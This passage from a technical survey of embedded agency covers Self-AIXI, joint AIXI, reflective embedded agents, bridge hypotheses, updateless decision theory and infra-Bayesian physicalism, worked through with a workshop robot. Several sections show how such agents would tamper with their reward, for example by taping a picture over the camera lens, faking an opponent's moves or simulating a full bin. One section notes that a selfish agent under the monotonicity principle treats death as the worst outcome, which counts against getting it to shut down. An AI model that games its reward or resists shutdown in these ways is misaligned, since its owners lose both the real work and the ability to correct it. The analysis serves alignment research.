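where *Q* is the discounted reward it expects if it takes *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. The agent optimises only its next action. But that action is at least as good as what ζ predicted, and it goes into the record from which ζ learns. The agent therefore comes to predict its own improvements, and later choices build on them.

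Suppose the workshop robot can fetch a tray, which takes one step without reward. If it then loads the tray, it earns 0.8 per step forever, so its future is worth 8. If it drops the tray, it earns nothing more. AIXI values fetching the tray at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, more than the 6 from ordinary work. Self-AIXI must also predict what it would do with a tray in its hand. If its self-model gives loading a probability of only 0.5, fetching is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6, so the robot carries on with ordinary work. It would load a tray if somebody handed it one, because loading is worth 8 and dropping is worth 0. But because it never fetches a tray, it never sees itself load one.

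The robot can use the action it is considering as evidence for such predictions. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that it runs "Carrier", a policy that fetches trays and loads them, or "Fumbler", which never fetches a tray and drops any it is given. Fetching a tray would rule out Fumbler, so the robot should expect to load the tray and value fetching at 7.2. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the 2023 paper leaves out this update and would give 3.6. They consider the omission a slip because it would turn Self-AIXI into a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, which doesn't fit the rest of the paper.

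### What the convergence result needs

Catt and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI by AIXI's own standard:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\big[V_\xi^*(h_t)-V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h_t)\big]\to 0$$

Here μ is the true environment, *V*\* is the value of planning perfectly with the mixture ξ, and the average is over histories that Self-AIXI produces. The proof starts from the fact that the self-model learns to predict the agent's actions. Once it does, the best next action is hardly better than the predicted one, and a policy that no single change can improve is usually close to the best possible.

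The result for Self-AIXI is deliberately about averages. AIXI doesn't meet the stronger standards of asymptotic optimality, and Cohen and colleagues showed that agents that do meet them explore so thoroughly that they destroy themselves. In a small set of experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

One condition is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in ζ. The 2023 paper assumes this without constructing a set of policies for which it holds. Adding the policy to the set doesn't work, because this changes the agent's predictions about itself, which may change its policy again.

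Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define the missing set. It contains every policy that a program with the oracle can compute, including the strategy ζ that players used to predict one another in repeated games. Such a program can also find the best next action given ζ and ξ, so the set includes Self-AIXI's policy, although that policy may randomise when two actions tie. Their first version of the theorem requires a mixture of environments that a program can compute to any precision without the oracle, which excludes some of the environment classes one would most like to use. In the second version, the environments and the policies share an oracle.

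The other condition, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", is still a problem. It limits how much worse the self-model may be after an unusual action than after the agent's usual ones. In the tray example, the robot's ordinary work falls short of the best plan by 7.2 − 6 = 1.2. After the robot fetches the tray, its self-model predicts a value of 4 when 8 is possible, a shortfall of 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second shortfall can be at most about 1.11 times the first, so this robot fails the condition.

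Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues call it slightly unnatural and note that nobody has proved it for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which weight all programs by their simplicity, so the conjecture looks doubtful for the most general agents. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose don't need the condition because they plan further ahead as time passes. Planning two steps ahead is enough for the robot with the tray, because it then chooses to load the tray instead of predicting whether it will.

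### Joint AIXI: actions as evidence about the world

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so its actions tell it nothing about the world. Joint AIXI drops this assumption. Each of its hypotheses νᵢ generates a whole history, in which actions and percepts alternate, and receives no input from the agent. To predict what follows an action, joint AIXI conditions on that action:

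$$\xi^U(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the initial weight of νᵢ, and ξ_U is the mixture of all the hypotheses. A hypothesis gains weight if it gives the action a higher probability than the mixture does. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses with equal weight. In one, the floor is dry and the robot takes the short route with probability 0.9. In the other, the floor is wet and it takes the short route with probability 0.3. When the robot considers the short route, its probability for a dry floor rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, although taking the route wouldn't dry the floor.

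This makes joint AIXI an action-evidential agent, like the one that declined the pill, and Wyeth and Hutter call its rule somewhat short-sighted.

### An environment that copies the action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a simple environment. The agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. AIXI learns this easily. It gives the copying environment some positive weight *c* at the start, and that environment predicts every percept with certainty. The probability AIXI gives the whole run of correct percepts therefore never falls below *c*.

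For joint AIXI, they prove that this probability falls to zero for some sequence of actions. The proof adapts an earlier result about predictors that see unpredictable examples with very predictable labels. Here the actions are the examples and the percepts are the labels.

The result assumes the worst possible sequence of actions, which no program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about those choices. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

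Wyeth and Hutter's positive result requires normalising the mixture. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next digit, like AIXI's, can add up to less than 1, and normalisation divides each by their sum so that they add up to 1. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

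Normalisation can't help an agent that expects the wrong digit, because it preserves the ratio between the two digits' probabilities. Since it does help in the copying environment, the uncorrected agent there must be losing probability to the possibility that no digit comes at all. For example, it might give 0.7 to the right digit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.299 to neither. Normalisation would raise the right digit's probability to 0.7/0.701, or about 0.999. If missing probability is the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues suggest, joint AIXI fails to learn this harmless environment because it keeps expecting to die.

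Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that turns each hypothesis into an environment, then mixes these environments and updates their weights only by how well they predicted the percepts. This mixture gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so it can't fail on the copying environment as joint AIXI does. They suggest that the mixture gives some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory.

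### Universes that contain the agent

Joint AIXI's own behaviour isn't among its hypotheses, so it lacks a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues first work out what follows if such an agent has a grain of truth. They then construct agents that do, using either reflective oracles or a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason about universes containing programs that use the same predictor.

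Their agent gives each universe λ a weight *w* and updates it twice per step, once on its action and once on the percept that follows:

$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

$$w(\lambda\mid hae)=w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid ha)}{\rho(e\mid ha)}$$

Here ρ is the mixture of all the universes. Its predictions of actions, ρ(*a* | *h*), are the agent's self-model, and its predictions of percepts, ρ(*e* | *ha*), are the agent's model of the environment.

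The convergence theorem concerns the true universe υ, which combines the true environment with the agent's actual policy. If ρ gives υ a grain of truth, then with probability 1

$$D_\infty(\rho,\upsilon\mid h_t)\to 0$$

where *D*∞ is the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and υ give to any future event. The agent eventually predicts the whole course of the future almost as well as anyone could, including its own actions and those of other learners. Ordinary Bayesian learning has similar theorems, but there the truth doesn't depend on the learner. Here, a different prior may lead to a different policy, and so to a different true universe. Designers therefore can't fix the truth first and then choose a prior that covers it.

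Beliefs about whole universes help most when the world contains something similar to the agent. Suppose the workshop has a second robot that runs the same program, and the first robot initially gives a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ both to its own policy and to the environment with the second robot. If it treats the two as independent, the pair has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and the first robot's total prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, can be as high as 200 bits. But "the other robot runs the same program" is a short addition to a description of the first robot, so a prior that favours simple universes might give the pair a weight of 2⁻¹¹⁰, which lowers the limit to 110 bits.

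These figures are upper limits, and the actual errors may not differ. Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs linking policy and environment predict at least as well as the same beliefs with the link removed, when averaged over universes according to the agent's prior. If the prior contains no such links, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

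Suppose the two robots play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The first robot believes that, whatever it does, there is an 80% chance that the second acts alike. An agent that treats its action as evidence then calculates:

$$\text{Cooperate: }0.8\times3+0.2\times0=2.4$$

$$\text{Defect: }0.8\times1+0.2\times5=1.8$$

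It therefore cooperates, and would do so for any chance above 5/7, or about 71%.

A causal decision theorist objects that the first robot's choice doesn't affect the second's. If the second robot cooperates with probability *q*, defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* and cooperating is worth 3*q*, so defecting is better by 1 + *q* whatever *q* is. The robots' choices are correlated because the robots share an origin, much as a fondness for cats came from the parasite. Few people would refuse to pet a kitten because their fondness for cats might come from a parasite.

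Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule. It allows cooperation that the causal rule excludes, and it resembles current predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason answers the objection. There is a better reply if the robots are exact copies that receive the same inputs and don't randomise, because then one can't defect while the other cooperates. At 80%, this can happen, and it matters a good deal whether the correlation comes from the robots' current reasoning or from a shared habit.

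The agents can also learn that they are copies. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. A lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent starts with probability α that the other is an exact copy and 1 − α that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let *m*ₖ be the prior probability that a policy defects for the first *k* rounds against a defector. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

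$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

With these payoffs, cooperating is better once the probability of a copy exceeds 1/2. Suppose α is 0.1 and *m*ₖ halves in each of the first four rounds. The probability of a copy rises from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64, so both agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. But if the prior gives a probability of 0.2 to policies that always defect against a defector, *m*ₖ never falls below 0.2. The probability of a copy then stays below 0.36, so the agents never cooperate.

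A causal agent may also learn to cooperate if it doesn't know how the game works. Meulemans and colleagues give it the hypothesis that the environment copies its action. If that were true, cooperating would cause the other player to cooperate. Two such agents can give each other evidence for this hypothesis and cooperate because of a false belief. So the two theories differ less in how agents behave than in why, at least for agents that have to learn the rules.

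### Beliefs that no evidence contradicts

Once the agents always cooperate, they become nearly certain that they will cooperate, and the five-and-ten problem returns. To compare cooperating with defecting, each agent needs a probability for how the other will respond if it defects, which it almost never does. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty": the agent must give every possible history a positive probability. An agent meets this requirement if the universes it considers possible include one in which everything happens at random.

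This makes the calculation possible but doesn't determine its result. Suppose an agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. However small ε is, the agent expects the other agent to defect if it does, so it cooperates. If it instead gives ε to the case where it defects and the other cooperates, it expects to gain by defecting. The two forecasts converge as ε shrinks, and only an actual defection would show which was right about the other agent's response.

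The problem is worse when agents must also learn how rewards work. For any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that match everything the agents observe and under which each policy is a best response (the paper's Proposition 4.29). The matching-pennies players who never dared to change their routines had such beliefs.

The proposition shows only that such beliefs exist, not that a sensible prior would produce them. But Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the value of information often isn't enough to make an agent test its belief that an action would be catastrophic, and they suggest adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents.

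### Self-prediction near the press

An embedded agent can represent its own destruction more directly than AIXI can, as a universe in which it stops acting. But Meulemans and colleagues say their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. An agent that reasons this way may favour universes in which it has survived. The following example is an inference from the definitions of the three designs.

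Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two universes. In "Crushed", the press destroys the robot's computer, and afterwards the robot does nothing and gets no reward. In "Unharmed", the robot passes through the press to a better bin, where it earns 0.7 per step forever. In both, entering the press takes one step without reward and ends with the same dark image. Staying out is worth 6.

AIXI treats Crushed as an environment that gives no reward, whatever action it receives. It values entering at 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7) = 3.15 and stays out. Joint AIXI supposes that it drops a bolt after the dark image. That action has practically no chance of happening in Crushed, so Joint AIXI treats it as strong evidence for Unharmed. It values entering at about 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and enters the press.

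| Agent | Value of entering | Enters? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 3.15 | No |
| Self-AIXI, if it expects to keep working | 3.15 | No |
| Joint AIXI | About 6.3 | Yes |
| Embedded agent that plans one step ahead | 3.15 | No |
| Embedded agent that plans two or more steps ahead | About 6.3 | Yes |

Self-AIXI avoids the mistake because its actions give it no evidence about the world. The one-step embedded agent avoids it by predicting its later actions instead of choosing them, so it accounts for the chance that it won't take any. Planning further ahead solved the problem with the tray, but here it makes the embedded agent overlook its own death. A causal theorist could fairly use this example as a second objection to the evidential rule.

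The example also gives Crushed half the weight, which is high for a robot that has never used the press. Predicting its own actions gives the robot no evidence about what the press does. If Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's performance, that performance is measured using AIXI's beliefs, including any mistaken belief that the press is safe.

A related difficulty arises if someone replaces the robot's program. The theorem about prediction holds for any policy, so it could cover a robot that behaves normally until a technician installs the simpleton, provided one of the universes describes this. But the theorems about agents' long-run behavior assume that each agent keeps choosing by its original rule, so they don't cover this robot after the replacement.

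### Self-prediction and the taped lens

Agents of all three designs would still have an incentive to tamper with their reward. This too is an inference, but a short one, because reward is still part of the percept and each agent still maximises it. Once the robot knows how the camera works, it prefers taping the picture over the lens to doing its task. Even a one-step planner does so if the picture and tape are at hand, because the tape stays up whatever the robot does next. If it had to fetch them first, it might never start, for the same reason that it never fetched the tray. That would prevent tampering only until its self-model improved.

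In Meulemans and colleagues' repeated games, each agent calculates its own reward from the actions it observes. This doesn't remove the problem either, because an agent with a delusion box could defect while showing itself a cooperating opponent, and so credit itself with the highest payoff in every round. Meulemans and colleagues exclude this by assuming that every agent sees the others' actions correctly.

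Hibbard's remedy is to define the utility function on the world model, but these universes don't contain enough for that. Each universe is a probability distribution over actions and percepts. The robot can use it to forecast the camera's count as accurately as one likes, but it has no variable for the bolts.

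## Agents that look for themselves as a computation in the world

A physicist's description of the workshop would include the bolts, unlike the universes of Meulemans and colleagues. It would also include the camera and the robot's computer, but nothing in it would mark the computer as "me". An agent that starts from such a description has to work out where its own computation takes place. Researchers call this problem naturalized induction, which means learning about the world from hypotheses in which the learner's own computation is one physical process among others.

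### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates the problem with an imaginary agent, Cai, which sees colours in groups of four and has to predict the next group. Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta.

Cai supposes that the world is a grid of three by three tiles, each of them black, white or grey, and that it is the black tile in the middle. It takes each group of colours to show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. It still needs one rule for how the tiles change and another for how each shade looks. Two combinations fit everything it has seen:

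| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| How shades look to Cai | Black looks cyan, white yellow and grey magenta | The same, except that grey looks cyan in the north |
| How tiles change | Adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, with extra rules for when white turns black and black turns white | Adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades |
| Next group | CYCM | CMCM |

The rule for how shades look is a bridge hypothesis, which links a physical description to the agent's experience. Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge than B but more complex physics. An agent can't judge the physics without also judging the bridge, because only the two together predict colours.

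Bensinger warns against simplifying only the agent's model of the world or only the bridges from that model to its experience. An agent that allows arbitrarily complicated bridges might conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If bridges have to be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

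A bridge is hard to specify because the robot's percepts are pixel values, while physical theories describe things like charges in a chip. Even if the robot examined its transistors under a microscope, it would still need a hypothesis about whether a positive voltage was its 1 or its 0. It also needs bridges from its decisions to its motors and from its computation to its hardware. The last bridge would let it predict that crushing the chip would end its choices, a possibility that the AIXI of the anvil argument cannot represent. Designers can't avoid the problem by building in one fixed bridge, because the hardware may change and the designers themselves aren't certain of the physics.

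Bridges are also hard to learn. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, expect that describing one takes more bits than describing the laws of physics. An agent that favours short hypotheses would then initially consider "I am a clump of dust in outer space" about as plausible as "I am a robot". AIXI could learn a thousand-bit bridge after roughly a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions, but practical algorithms may need far longer. For example, the time an agent needs to guess an *n*-digit password grows exponentially with *n*.

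Another of their examples is a towel thrown over a camera. "All pixels are black" is a very short description of a percept, so an agent like AIXI gives real weight to the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when its camera goes dark. That hypothesis is very complicated in physical terms, because nothing in physics singles out this camera.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes a stranger risk, in which intelligent beings in a universe with simpler physics simulate the robot's percepts and store them somewhere easy to describe. The hypothesis that the robot lives in their simulation would then need a much shorter bridge than the true hypothesis. If this made it 100 bits shorter overall, its prior weight would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as large. The beings could keep the simulation matched to reality until a chosen moment, then falsify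 a prediction to make the robot do something irreversible. Kosoy admits that this sounds absurd, but she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tries to do without separate bridges. In its simplest form, the world is a program *W*, the agent is a program *A*, and the agent knows the text of both. Its preferences are about how *W* runs. For each output *a* that it could give, the agent looks for a true statement of the form

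$$A()=a\ \Rightarrow\ W()=w$$

and then gives the output whose *w* it likes best. If *W* contains a copy of *A*, or any calculation equivalent to it, the agent's output has consequences there. Nobody has to tell the agent where in the world it is.

The idea relies on mathematical truths having physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, implies that no computer will ever find positive whole numbers with *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. *A*'s output is also a mathematical truth. If two robots both run *A*, then *W* contains *A* twice, and supposing that *A* cooperates determines what both robots do.

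In the full theory, the agent has a prior over many possible world programs. It chooses its whole policy, a mapping from percepts to actions, in advance. The theory is called updateless because the agent does not revise its beliefs about the world as percepts arrive.

This seems to solve the problem of the press. A robot that considers closing the press on its computer would see that *W* then contains no calculation through which its later outputs could affect anything. It would avoid the press unless it had another reason to want that result.

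Some supporters of the theory argued on LessWrong that it also removes wireheading completely, because the agent's preferences are about *W* and not about what it sees. A sceptic replied that all our knowledge of the world comes through our senses, and that the claim was only a story without the mathematics. Hibbard's agent design already deals with the objection about the senses, but the request for mathematics is fair, because somebody has to specify which features of a run of *W* count as bolts. If *W* describes only particles, this is the same problem de Blanc faced.

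The most serious gap is again the five-and-ten problem, which concerns the outputs that the algorithm doesn't give. If *A* outputs "work", it is vacuously true that taping the lens would fill the bin, and also that it would blow up the workshop. Neither updateless decision theory nor logical induction provides a way to pick out the sensible consequences. Supporters of the theory knew of algorithms that reach a utility level fixed in advance, where the problem allows it, but they knew of none that finds the highest level in general.

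The theory also leaves open which prior over world programs to use, how to recognise a calculation equivalent to *A* in a world made of particles, and what the agent should do when someone gives it a new sensor.

### Sets of probability distributions

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism fills two of these gaps by giving a rule for which computations a physical world runs and defining what would follow from each output the agent might give. The rule depends on their earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent doesn't rank the distributions in the set by likelihood, and it judges each plan by the distribution under which that plan does worst.

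Suppose the robot has a plan that is worth 10 if a spare part arrives and 0 if it doesn't, while ordinary work is worth 6. Its hypothesis allows any probability of arrival from 0.4 to 0.9. In the worst case the plan has an expected value of 4, so the robot keeps working. If it had used the middle of the range, 0.65, it would have valued the plan at 6.5 and chosen it. As long as the true probability lies in that range, the robot can expect at least its worst-case value.

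An agent smaller than its world has to leave part of that world undescribed, and infra-Bayesian hypotheses can do this. Filan and Kosoy discuss an agent that sees one binary digit a day. The digits on even days follow a pattern, but those on odd days follow no pattern the agent knows of. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all wrong about the odd days may also fail to learn the pattern on even days. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even days exactly and allow anything on the odd ones.

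### Which computations a world runs

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computations. The physical part is a set of states the world might be in, which each hypothesis may describe in its own terms, such as trays, atoms or quantum fields. The computational part is a set of possibilities for what every program outputs. The two parts are connected, so a robot can be sure that the number on a screen will match a program's output without knowing what that output will be.

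On this theory, a world runs a program if the world would look different depending on what the program outputs. Suppose the robot's program receives the input "green light" and outputs "left" or "right", and a tray ends up on the left or right of the bench. Under the hypothesis "Connected", the tray always ends up on the side the program outputs, while under "Disconnected" it can end up on either side whatever the program outputs.

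Kosoy and Appel turn this idea into a mathematical operation that they call the bridge transform. It adds a set *α* to each possibility, containing all the outputs that the physical state leaves open. If a hypothesis only sorts combinations into possible and impossible, without probabilities, the rule for an output *y*, a set *α* and a physical state *x* is

$$(y,\alpha,x)\text{ is allowed}\iff y\in\alpha\ \text{ and }\ (y',x)\text{ is possible for every }y'\in\alpha$$

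If the tray is on the left, Connected allows only the set {left}. The physical state determines the output, so the world runs the program. Disconnected allows the set {left, right}, so the world may not be running it.

Probabilities give intermediate answers. Suppose the tray ends up on the left with probability 0.9 if the program outputs "left" and 0.2 if it outputs "right". The relevant quantity is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

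$$d=\tfrac12\sum_x\big|P(x\mid\text{left})-P(x\mid\text{right})\big|=\tfrac12(0.7+0.7)=0.7$$

The world then runs the program with probability at least 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the part the two distributions share, which would be the same whatever the program did.

The rule needs hypotheses that leave the program's output undetermined. An ordinary Bayesian agent that is already certain the program outputs "left" has no alternative to compare this with. Kosoy and Appel report that with Bayesian hypotheses, the transform implies, more or less, that every program is always running.

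### How the agent finds itself

A program can contain its own text, so the robot can apply this rule to itself. Its program takes a history of actions and percepts and returns an action. A hypothesis therefore predicts that the robot will see a green light if how the world looks depends on what the robot's program does with the input "green light". If no input passes this test, the robot doesn't exist in that world and can more or less ignore it.

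Kosoy and Appel say that their hypotheses need no bridge rules and so carry no penalty for them. This is slightly overstated, because a hypothesis still has to describe how physical states depend on the outputs of programs. Kosoy told Filan that the agent learns these connections from evidence. But the description no longer has to single out one camera, so covering the lens with a towel doesn't make a change in the laws of physics more plausible. The simulators also lose the advantage of their short bridge rules, though they could still attempt their attack.

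The number of copies makes no difference, because a world either runs the program on a given input or doesn't. Kosoy defends this by questioning how copies should be counted. Two servers in different rooms may seem to be two copies, but it is much less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is one copy or two.

The robot compares policies by supposing that its program follows each one in turn and keeping only the possibilities consistent with that supposition. Evaluating the choice to take the ten-dollar bill no longer requires dividing by zero, because the hypotheses don't fix the program's output. The hypotheses must still correctly describe what would happen next.

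The robot also has to allow for false memories. Somebody might run its program on ten years of invented experiences. If a policy had to cover that case, the robot could never rely on its memory and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a policy determine the program's output on a history only if the world also ran the program on every earlier part of that history. Any computer that the robot consults must have given it true answers as well. The agent chooses

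$$\pi^{*}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta\in B_\pi}\ \sum_{y,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

Here *B*_π is the set of distributions that fit policy π, after the transform and after averaging over hypotheses by their prior weights. The probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than 1. The agent tries to keep the loss *L* small, which depends on what programs output and on which of them the world runs. As a check, Kosoy and Appel prove that the theory gives the usual results for a world that has a boundary between agent and environment, as long as nobody in that world simulates the agent.

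The theory has no obvious counterpart to AIXI, because the definition uses the agent's program and an incomputable agent has none. Kosoy and Appel instead score a program by how rarely a randomly chosen policy does at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 does, the program scores 10 bits.

### What counts as success

A selfish agent, in this theory, cares only about what its own program experiences. Kosoy and Appel suggest the following loss for it:

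$$L_{\text{phys}}=\min_{h\ \text{experienced}}\ \max_{d\ \text{extending}\ h}L(d)$$

Here *h* is a history on which the world has run the agent, and *d* is a complete life that begins with *h*. Suppose the robot lives for at most three steps and loses 1 for every step without a bolt in view. If it works for one step and then crushes its computer, the world never runs its program again. The formula assigns the worst value, a loss of 1, to each of the two missing steps, so the total loss is 2, compared with 0 for working throughout. The robot therefore avoids the press, provided its hypotheses correctly describe what the press does to its computer.

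But the "min" means that only the best-off copy counts. If a robot were sure that a luckier copy elsewhere would work for all three steps, it would have no selfish reason to stay out of the press. Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary.

A selfish robot still tapes its lens, because its loss depends on what it sees. For the loss to be about the bolts themselves, it must depend on states that the robot doesn't observe. The robot's designers supply a program *T*, which calculates the next state of a workshop from the present one, and a rule for what the camera shows in each state. The loss counts the bolts in the states that the world calculates by running *T*. If the robot tapes its lens, the camera shows a full bin but the bin in the state is still empty, so the false picture doesn't count as success.

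A real workshop runs *T* in the required sense, because events there would be different if *T* gave different results. But a detailed simulation of a workshop runs *T* too. Kosoy accepts that for such an agent there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it, and that one built to make paperclips would value simulated paperclips. The robot could therefore succeed by its own standard by simulating a full bin, which would be no more useful to owners who need bolts than a picture over the lens.

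### The monotonicity principle

The main objection to the theory is based on a detail of the bridge transform. When the tray is on the left, Disconnected allows the set {left, right}, but it also allows {left} alone, because removing other members from an allowed set never breaks the rule. So the robot can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason for this is that any description of the world, however detailed, may be a rough summary of a finer one that reveals more running programs. For example, atoms may run programs that a description in terms of trays doesn't show.

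The agent plans for the worst case. If it prefers that some program not run, the worst case is that the program runs no matter what the agent does, so the preference can't affect its actions. The loss might as well obey the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes things worse.

In an example from the discussion of Kosoy and Appel's article, an agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose the red room is pleasant, the green room is agony, and the designers assign the losses in the middle column below. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent acts as if the loss in each case were the worst loss among that case and all cases in which more programs run.

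| Experiences known to occur | Loss the designers wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Red room only | 1 | 5 |
| Green room only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

When the red room already exists, the designers would strongly prefer to prevent the agony, since that lowers their loss from 5 to 1. The agent is indifferent between a red room with agony and one without. It also treats an empty world as no better than one that contains only agony.

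In general, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never do harm. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, which Kosoy and Appel note counts against getting it to shut down. Most people, by contrast, can imagine a world worse than none. Kosoy and Appel offer four possible responses, roughly from the most plausible to the least:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but human beings aren't perfect physicalists, and evolution had no need to make them so.
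- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- No agent can be certain that death is the end, because it has never died before. A person who seems to prefer death to suffering may really be giving weight to some kind of afterlife.
- The principle is right, and we should accept its consequences.

The appeal to an afterlife seems strained, because someone can think it better for a world of torment never to exist without believing that anyone would survive its absence.

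Kosoy and Appel also argue that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that applied it to its user's preferences would choose wrongly if it had to decide between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then much would already have gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no incentive to do so. They acknowledge they may have overlooked other failures. The table suggests that an AI could also fail in a more ordinary way, by simulating suffering people as part of a calculation and not counting this as bad. In a review a year later, Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

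### A version without the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing the transform. The new "conservative" transform starts from the possibilities that leave as many outputs open as the hypothesis allows. For Disconnected, it keeps {left, right} and drops {left}. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. The agent can then act on the losses the designers wrote and prefer a world with only the red room to a world with both rooms.

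In the new version, an agent still can't be certain of a result that nothing in its world computes. It can treat 7 × 9 = 63 as settled only if, for example, somebody works it out or arranges objects in a seven-by-nine grid. But it can have partial knowledge without a full computation. An agent that wants to avoid simulating a suffering person could use rough reasoning to narrow down how the person would react, and stop before the simulation became detailed enough to count as the person.

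Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and rejected it, because it spoils the agreement between rough and detailed descriptions of the same world. Under Disconnected, the new transform concludes that the robot's program isn't running. A more detailed description might show the program running in the wiring under the bench, which would reverse the conclusion. An agent could therefore be confident that nobody is suffering merely because its physics is too coarse to show the suffering. An agent also still can't confidently learn that a program isn't running, although it can learn that one is.

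Neither version comes with a proof that the agent learns about dangers in time. The 2021 article proves no bounds on the agent's losses. Kosoy told Filan that simple bounds should be possible to prove where a harmless experiment can reveal which world the agent is in, because the agent would then do about as well as if it had known from the start. Trying out the press is not harmless, so this argument doesn't apply to it. An agent can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because some mistakes are irreversible, so later work on learning in this framework concentrates on what the agent can learn about mathematics by running computations.
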